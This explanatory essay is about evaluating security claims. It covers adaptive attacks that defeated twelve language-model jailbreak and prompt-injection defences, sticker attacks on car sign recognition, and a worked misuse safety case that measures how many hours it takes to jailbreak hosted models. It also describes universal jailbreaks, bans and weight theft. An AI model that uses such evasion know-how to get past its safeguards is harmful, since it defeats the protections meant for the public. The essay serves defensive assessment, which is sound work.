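A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is a warning sign of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses this as one of its tests and reports signs of masking in two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. Suppose a white-box attack on the vendor's hardened model succeeds 5% of the time and a query attack 40%. The worst case is then at least 40%, so the vendor should not average the two figures or report 5% as the worst case. The testers also need a better white-box attack.

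For this reason, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls for tests at both levels of access. These tests may still not be enough, because masking can also defeat query attacks that rely on the model's scores. Attacks that use only the model's final decision are less affected, and outsiders can use them without seeing any scores. A vendor should include at least one such attack in its tests.

### Twelve defences and attackers who knew about them

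An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific defence. A fixed test set, by contrast, is a list of attacks that worked on some earlier system. Fixed sets take little effort to run and make it easy to compare products, and they have become common in tests of language models.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with whichever of their methods seemed most likely to defeat it, and used plenty of computing power.

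Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the attacker. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These are some of the results:

| Type of defence | Success with a fixed test set | Success with an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model (two defences) | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks (one defence) | 2% | 96% |
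| A separate filter (the most resistant of four) | not comparable | 71% |

A defence that scores well on a fixed set of attacks may have learned only that set. Its designers often use known attacks to build or train it, then test it on attacks of the same kind. Arp and colleagues found the same mistake in the Android data, but a defence also faces an opponent who is looking for whatever its designers left out.

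People did better still. More than 500 joined an online contest against some of the defences, with limited information about them. On a selected group of tasks, people succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The scoring favoured the people somewhat, because a case counted as a success if any one of them managed it, so the result does not show that a typical person does better than the software. But a system open to the public also faces many people at once, so a vendor that runs only automated tests will probably underestimate its attackers.

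One defence depended partly on attackers not knowing how it worked. The automated attack beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. Secrecy therefore cut the attack's success rate by about 19 percentage points, which is far too little to rely on.

The study also has limits as evidence about real danger. The team wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken and did not try to keep costs down, so the reported rates are a poor guide to what an attacker with an afternoon and $50 could do. Each test used the original paper's setup where possible, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. The researchers say that filters still have some value because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Measuring how many attackers a defence would deter requires a different experiment.

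### Altered traffic signs and commercial cars

Laboratory tests made language-model defences look safer than they were, but most laboratory results on traffic signs made commercial products look more vulnerable than later tests found. Researchers have shown since 2017 that stickers or printed patterns can stop a model from recognising a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions, but it remained unclear whether other cars would fail too.

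*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks that hide a sign from a car, using four popular car models that the researchers borrowed or rented. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two surrogate models. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed-limit signs, including one that could read both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, and the researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

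| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, as first published | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| **All three** | **51.6% on average** | **2 of 30 (6.7%)** |

The average success rate fell to about an eighth of the published figure, but the results for individual combinations of attack and car are more useful. In the two combinations that worked, both involving the same car, the car missed the stop sign in all three runs. The laboratory figure of 18.9% for RP2 had understated the danger to that car's owners. The attack with the best published record, which had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, failed every time. Laboratory success did not predict which attack would work on which product.

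Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the cars' design and found that three of the four remember signs. Once such a car recognises a sign, it keeps that result until it has driven past, even if the sign has been out of view for a minute. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to succeed every time the car might recognise it. If the car gets ten independent chances and the attack works 90% of the time, the probability that the sign stays hidden is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory also makes fake signs more likely to work. If a fake has a 10% chance of fooling the model each time, the probability that the car accepts it at least once in ten chances is about 65%.

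The researchers recalculated the results of older attacks to account for this. With full access to the model, RP2 hid the sign in 57% of measurements but would have hidden it from a car with memory only 6.6% of the time. For SIB, the figure fell from 87% to 45%. SIB also has a version that makes the model see a sign where there is none. By the usual measure, which tests the model alone, the hiding attack was about three times as effective as the fake sign. Once the calculation included memory, the fake sign succeeded about twice as often, so the usual measure had overstated the danger of the hiding attack and understated that of the fake sign.

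Memory cannot fully explain the results on the road, though. The only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that failed had it. Differences between the cars' models, cameras or training data may matter as much.

The road tests resembled laboratory tests in some respects. They took place on the roof of a car park, in sunshine, at 5 mph. A faster car would have less time to recognise each sign, which could make signs easier to hide. The researchers rebuilt the attacks themselves because nobody had published the code. Three runs are also very few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three in about one case in 16. Wang and colleagues ran statistical tests on the overall rate but acknowledge that they could not do so for single combinations.

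They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. The results are sound evidence about those four models, and they also show that it is risky to generalise from one model to others.

### Running a test that can support a claim

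Most of these problems have practical remedies. The malware vendor can reduce them with a test in four parts.

**Test at several levels of access.** The vendor should run the same task for attackers with different access, starting with the outsider it considers most likely and ending with someone who has everything. The results might look like this, with invented rates:

| Tester's access | Queries to the cloud | Malicious files with at least one version that passed |
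|---|---|---|
| Public information only | none | 2% |
| Installed product and one licence, for one day | 200 | 4% |
| Installed product and 50 licences, for a week | 70,000 | 11% |
| Parameters of every layer | unlimited | 35% |

The second row describes an ordinary customer and the third a determined one. The fourth estimates what would happen if someone stole the cloud model. If the fourth row's rate were lower than the third's, the vendor would know that its white-box test had failed, perhaps because of hidden gradients. If the training data is secret, the vendor can add a row for each side of its two-team test.

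A plot of success rate against the attacker's budget is more useful than a single rate because it shows how quickly attacks improve with more resources. Suppose the success rate is 4% after 200 queries, 10% after 10,000 and 11% after 70,000. The curve has nearly flattened, so more queries by this method would probably add little. In the Magika experiments, Nasr and colleagues found such diminishing returns when they gave an attack more computing power. If the rate instead rose from 4% to 10% to 25%, the vendor could not infer how attackers with larger budgets would do. Even a flat curve describes only the attack that was tested, and a better attack could succeed more often. The phishing contest is a reason to record the testers' working hours as well as their queries.

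Testers should test the whole system, starting where an attacker would, with a file that arrives on a customer's computer, and counting a success only when the malware does its damage. This gives the vendor credit for every layer that works, and it reveals failures that no test of a single model would find. For example, if Magika misidentifies an attachment's type, the file may go to the wrong malware scanner. Nasr and colleagues studied how such a mistake can weaken or defeat Gmail's entire malware detection. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the software that shrinks an image before a model receives it. The shrunken image shows something different from the original, so the system gets the original wrong even though the model correctly labels the image it receives.

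The test data should also resemble what the system will meet in use. Malicious and harmless files should come from the same kinds of source and date from after the vendor finished training. Otherwise the vendor may repeat the mistake made with the Android detector and measure how well its model recognises a file's source instead of how well it detects malware.

Every test leaves some attacks untried, such as poisoning, attacks on the update system, or theft by someone with more time than the testers had. The vendor should list these gaps beside the result. It should also let someone outside the team that built the defence look for more, and tell them how the defence works. A team that has spent a year on a product has an interest in finding it secure, and is likely to test for the attacks it has already thought of.

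### Wording the result

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues write that a test cannot prove a defence secure and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The wording of a claim should leave that possibility open. Besides naming the attack and the attacker, the vendor should follow a few rules that come from the cases above:

- Give counts as well as percentages. "Failed in three of three runs" warns a reader in a way that "0% success" does not.
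- Say whether the testers designed their attacks for this defence or took them from a list.
- Name the part that the testers attacked, and do not pass off a result about a model as one about a product.
- Keep an average from hiding an attack that always works.
- Say which systems and conditions the result covers, and, as Le recommends, when it would not hold.

The rules apply equally to warnings. A researcher who exaggerates a danger can cause a firm to spend money on the wrong defence.

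The vendor's slogan was that its detector "resists 95% of attacks". Suppose that its only test used recent malware that nobody had altered. It could then say:

In September 2026, the complete product detected 1,900 of 2,000 malicious files that first appeared in August, and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless files from the same period. Nobody had altered the files to evade the detector, so the test did not measure how well the product resists evasion.

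To make a claim about evasion, the vendor can use the second row of its access table and state the attacks, the 200 queries and the date.

A developer of one of the language-model defences might have claimed that it "stops 99% of prompt injections". After the 2025 study, the claim should read:

A fixed set of published attacks, none of them designed for this defence, succeeded 1% of the time. Researchers with a large computing budget who designed an attack for it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nobody has measured the success rate of attackers with small budgets.

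Such a defence may still be worth having if it is cheap, but a customer who reads this will not treat the defence as a reason to give the model access to anything valuable.

The third claim errs in the other direction: "Stickers make cars miss stop signs." The road tests support something narrower:

In sunshine and at 5 mph, two of six sticker designs made one car model miss a stop sign in all three runs. All six designs failed in all three runs against a second car model. The researchers did not test stop signs at normal speeds, at night or in rain.

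## A worked assessment: the misuse safeguards of a language model

Almost anyone can open an account to use a hosted language model. If its developer claims that its safeguards keep people from getting dangerous help, that claim has to depend, rather than on who has access, on how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and how many people will make that effort.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could argue for such a claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The hypothetical developer in the paper has a model that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it answered every request, so the argument depends on the safeguards.

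### The claim and whom it covers

The developer claims that the assistant, with its safeguards in place, doesn't raise the expected harm from a certain kind of misuse above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold and the unit, such as deaths or financial damage per year.

The attacker is a "novice", which means one person with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

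This definition leaves out specialists, funded groups and states. The safety case covers them with a separate claim that the assistant can push the risk over the threshold only by helping novices in one particular way. The evidence for this claim is experts' judgement of the model's results in capability tests. An assessor should examine that judgement closely, because none of the later measurements cover a trained specialist or a group with $50,000.

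The access table needs a row for each way of reaching the model. An ordinary customer can send inputs and read outputs. Some customers can also fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, warns that this may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. Anthropic also lets some users work without the classifiers that block dangerous content, so someone who stole one of those users' logins would face fewer obstacles than an ordinary customer.

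The hypothetical developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on every input and output. It checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests and pays people who report jailbreaks. It retrains the system every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Little of this relies on secrecy, since the testers know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice will.

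### Measuring effort in hours

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of an attempt at misuse, and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. Testers then try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. A curve for each tester shows how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

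Bans would distort this measurement, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. The assessors therefore ban nobody in the main test. Whenever a tester would have lost an account, they tell the tester and add hours to the tester's total. A second team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

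The test also needs a correction for patching. A novice who finds a weakness may need only a few answers a day, and the developer may have fixed it by the next morning. A tester who finds the same weakness could use it on the whole set of requests in one afternoon, so the developer patches the test system every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

### From hours to expected harm

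The developer puts these hours into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it:

U = R(safeguarded assistant) − R(no assistant)

Each risk R has the same form:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t. The integral is the average probability of success across all attempts.

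Experts estimate p(t) for novices with no assistant and for novices whose assistant has no safeguards. The safeguarded version follows from the test results:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests, plus the time E(r) it takes to evade the safeguards. The safeguards therefore delay novices but don't otherwise change what they can achieve.

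Because of a misprint, the paper's formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the assistant without safeguards. Taken literally, the formula would make the added harm zero or negative however weak the safeguards were. The intended curve is clearly the one for novices with no assistant.

Much of the model's input is expert opinion. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should instead measure how much a language model adds to what people can do with conventional tools. AISI measured this for one step of laboratory work, writing an experimental protocol. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with people who used only the internet. This is useful evidence about planning, but it doesn't show how many of the non-experts could have carried out the protocol.

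### Which assumption carries the claim

Clymer and colleagues leave their example values to an interactive website, so the figures here are illustrative:

- Novices make 50 attempts a year and spend an average of three months on each, at 160 working hours a month.
- A successful attempt causes $1 billion of damage.
- Each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of success with no assistant, and 1 point with an assistant that has no safeguards.
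- The developer will accept up to $100 million a year of added damage.

With no assistant, the expected damage is 50 × 0.3% × $1 billion, or $150 million a year. With an assistant that has no safeguards, it is $1.5 billion a year, so the assistant adds $1.35 billion.

Suppose that novices have to spend h hours evading the safeguards for every eight-hour day of useful work. Their progress slows by a factor of 1 + h/8, and the assistant adds $1.5 billion ÷ (1 + h/8) − $150 million. The table gives the added damage per year for different numbers of attempts:

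| Time needed to evade the safeguards | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $135 million | $1.35 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 7 hours, once | $133 million | $1.33 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 7 hours per day of useful work | $65 million | $650 million | $6.5 billion |
| 40 hours per day of useful work | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 70 hours per day of useful work | $0.4 million | $4 million | $38 million |

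The claim depends most on whether novices have to repeat the work. Seven hours of work done once hardly matters to someone prepared to spend three months. But if the developer's patches make novices find a new method each day, the seven hours needed each time cut the added damage by about half.

Bans can matter more than the jailbreak. Suppose novices lose an account after every two days of useful work and need 40 hours to get a new one. Replacing accounts then adds 20 hours per day of useful work, which reduces the added damage from $650 million to $193 million. An assessor should therefore examine the test of the identity checks as carefully as the main test.

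As long as the assistant doesn't affect the number of attempts, the added damage is proportional to that number. But above 72 hours per day of useful work, the formula gives novices a lower chance of success with the assistant than without it. They would presumably stop using it, so the added damage should count as zero, however many novices there are. A developer that can show this doesn't need a good estimate of the number of attackers.

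The model assumes that the assistant has no effect on how many people try, which is doubtful. If news of a capable assistant doubled the attempts from 50 to 100, the added damage at 40 hours would rise from $100 million to $350 million, because the extra attempts wouldn't have happened without the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that a developer who chooses cautious values for every parameter could raise false alarms. The calculation is probably more useful for showing which measurements to improve than for producing a dollar figure.

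### The hours that UK AISI has measured

AISI tests safeguards by having its experts look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. It had found one for every system it had tested by December 2025. In most of its published comparisons, the requests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend most heavily. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's team, gives further comparisons:

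| What AISI compared | Expert time needed |
|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes for the older, over 7 hours for the newer |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes for some, about 5 hours for others |
| One model, two kinds of request | about 5 hours for biological misuse, about 10 minutes for other harmful requests |

The kind of request matters as much as the model. A developer that quotes the five-hour figure in a general claim about misuse would be off by a factor of 30 for most of what its safeguards are supposed to stop. AISI attributes the improvements mainly to the money and work developers put into their defences. In data from a public contest, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

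The fortyfold increase between the first two models is based on times for different tasks. AISI's experts broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the newer model, so the ten minutes is the time to repeat an attack, while the seven hours includes the time to find one. If someone published the newer attack, repeating it might also take minutes.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert but hasn't said how much longer, and the estimate of added damage is very sensitive to this. If novices need ten times as long, seven hours become 70, and the added damage falls from $650 million to $4 million, provided the patches force them to start again each day.

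Automation may reduce the human time an attack takes. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An assessor should therefore record how much computation an attack uses as well as the hours of human work.

Developers' descriptions are a poor substitute for such measurements. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to defeat the model's protections against cyber misuse and couldn't verify the final fix. Both statements can be true, since a company's strongest safeguards may still be defeated within hours.

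### Whether paid testers stand for real misusers

The testers have several advantages over a novice. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them more if they succeed and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a novice needs answers in a useful order. They also learn the score of each answer, while a novice may waste weeks on a wrong one.

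The testers' motives are a weak point. Contractors who own shares in the developer would lose money if they delayed a release, so Clymer and colleagues rule out shareholdings. Testers may also get bored after weeks without success. The developer can partly solve this with a public bounty that pays only for results.

The number of users is a bigger problem. The safety case requires the testers to be more competent on average than individual novices, and a small team could meet that condition. After release, however, the system may face millions of people, including some more skilled than any of the testers. Most of them don't want to hurt anyone, but one may find a jailbreak and post it for fun.

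The average of the testers' curves is therefore a reasonable estimate for a novice working alone. The best tester's curve is a better guide to the risk that someone finds a method and shares it, though even that curve is probably too optimistic. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* accepts that new methods will emerge after release and that more people will try them. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue for as long as the model is available, with testers who can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice would.

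### After one person shares a working method

Once a universal jailbreak is shared, anyone can evade the safeguards with almost no effort until the developer fixes the problem. Clymer and colleagues simulated this for their hypothetical developer by assuming that the safeguards suddenly stopped working entirely. In their example, the annual rate of harm took three months to pass the threshold, because novices need time to finish an attempt. The developer had promised to respond within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues treat one month as short enough.

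The three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings, and the threshold can hide harm that is already on its way. A novice who gets a month of free help keeps what they have learned after the developer closes the gap. In the illustrative calculation, one month without working safeguards adds about $112 million of expected damage, more than the developer accepts for a whole year. Three weeks would add about $78 million. If novices otherwise needed 70 hours for each day of useful work, three weeks would fall just within the developer's limit.

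Publicity could make this worse, because the simulation assumes that a shared jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. The argument also fails for any harm that someone could cause within days or with only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

The price of a jailbreak can serve as an early warning. The hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. If a method were on sale for $500, a novice would no longer have to spend the hours given in the safety case.

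### How developers and rules name the attacker

Real policies rarely define their attackers as precisely as the safety case does. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The safeguards are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and to stop people from stealing the model's weights, and each aim has its own set of attackers.

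For misuse, the standard mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons and people with "relatively modest resources and expertise", as Anthropic put it when it presented the 2026 rewrite of its policy. The earlier policy described these people as having basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Such people are more skilled than the novice in the safety case, so a developer that tested only against complete beginners would not have tested the claim that this policy implies.

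For theft, ETO's summary lists non-state attackers. The security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic also promised further work on threats from sophisticated insiders.

The amendment is small, but it could remove many people from the count without making them less dangerous. Its effect depends on who qualifies as "sophisticated". An assessor should ask how many employees and contractors fall under the exclusion, and what would stop each of them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so the assessor should also check that any exclusion quoted from the 2025 version still applies.

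The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves more of the definition to the developer. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate security measures depend on the developer's stated "Security Goal". The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

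According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers must specify which attackers their measures are meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The code requires background checks for people who can read or alter unreleased weights, training in recognising insider threats, isolated environments around models, and checks for tampering with training data. It also calls for regular independent reviews.

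This is close to asking for a threat model. Whether a developer can include insiders in general but leave out sophisticated ones depends on how regulators read the requirement. Two developers can also follow the code and make quite different claims, so a customer has to read each company's stated goal.

### Limiting who gets the strongest functions

OpenAI handled part of the risk from GPT-6 Astra differently, by limiting who could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model as Critical for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers had access for this work, and OpenAI planned to extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

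The rest of the model had a wider release in September 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that it would go first to organisations in an access programme and within days to paying ChatGPT users and software developers.

Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers. Suppose one user in 10,000 would misuse the cyber functions. Ten million users would include about 1,000 misusers, while 2,000 users chosen at random would probably include none. Vetting should reduce the number further, although criminals and spies have a strong reason to get vetted or steal a vetted user's account.

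The restriction works only as well as the barrier between the two groups. OpenAI distinguishes Astra's test results with Daybreak Blue access from those in its default configuration, which suggests that both use the same model. If so, an ordinary user with a jailbreak could reach at least some of the restricted abilities, and the count of potential attackers would again include everyone with an account. AISI's tests of Astra with its safeguards off, on a hardened network, give an idea of what such a user might gain.

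OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% in the same tests. This is a clear improvement, but the result can't go into the uplift model, which requires an estimate of how long a determined person takes to get the answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra refuses more kinds of request from users the company has flagged as high-risk, which helps only if the company flags misusers before they succeed.

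Stricter safeguards have drawbacks, as hardened models do. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate security work. A defender who is refused help fixing a flaw may leave it open to an attacker, so an assessment should also count the harm from wrong refusals.

Access can also change soon after an assessment. On 29 September, less than a month after the release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An assessor would need to give dots their own row in the access table and check whether the same bans and monitoring apply.

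### If the weights get out

Nearly all the effort that the safety case expects attackers to need comes from safeguards the developer runs on its own servers. Someone who has the weights can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and run it without classifiers, identity checks or bans. In the illustrative calculation, the added damage from novices who can obtain and run such a copy returns to almost $1.35 billion a year.

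The safety case assumes that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because nobody outside the developer seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. This is its least convincing assumption, because stealing the weights has the same effect as removing the safeguards, and RAND's report lists many ways to attempt the theft. The developer needs a separate claim about security against theft by attackers much stronger than novices.

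A state that steals a model may keep it to itself. Novices then gain nothing, and the claim about them may still hold. But if the thief publishes or sells the weights, or the developer releases them, the claim about the hosted assistant is no longer much evidence of what novices can do.

Some protection can remain if the model never learned the dangerous material. In October 2026, AISI published an assessment of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered their training data. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. The result may not apply to language models, which learn from a much wider range of text.

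Another company's release can also change the meaning of the claim. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that is nearly as capable as the hosted assistant, and novices who use it gain 0.8 percentage points a month. The expected damage without the hosted assistant would rise from $150 million to $1.2 billion. Novices would have no reason to spend 40 hours on evasion for each day of useful work from the hosted assistant, so the damage it adds would fall from $100 million to zero. The release would improve the developer's figure while making the world more dangerous. A developer that makes a claim about added harm should therefore also state the total expected damage and which other tools it assumed novices already had.

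### Writing the claim out

With the illustrative figures, and assuming that tests had found a cost of at least 70 hours, the developer could write:

As of December 2026, we estimate that the hosted assistant adds less than $100 million a year to the expected damage from novices who work alone and have less than $30,000, which would be $150 million without it. We assume 50 attempts a year, and that each day of useful help takes at least 70 hours of evasion, including time lost to bans. The estimate allows for a shared jailbreak that works for up to three weeks a year. It does not cover specialists, funded groups, insiders, harms that take only a few days to cause, or anyone who has the weights.
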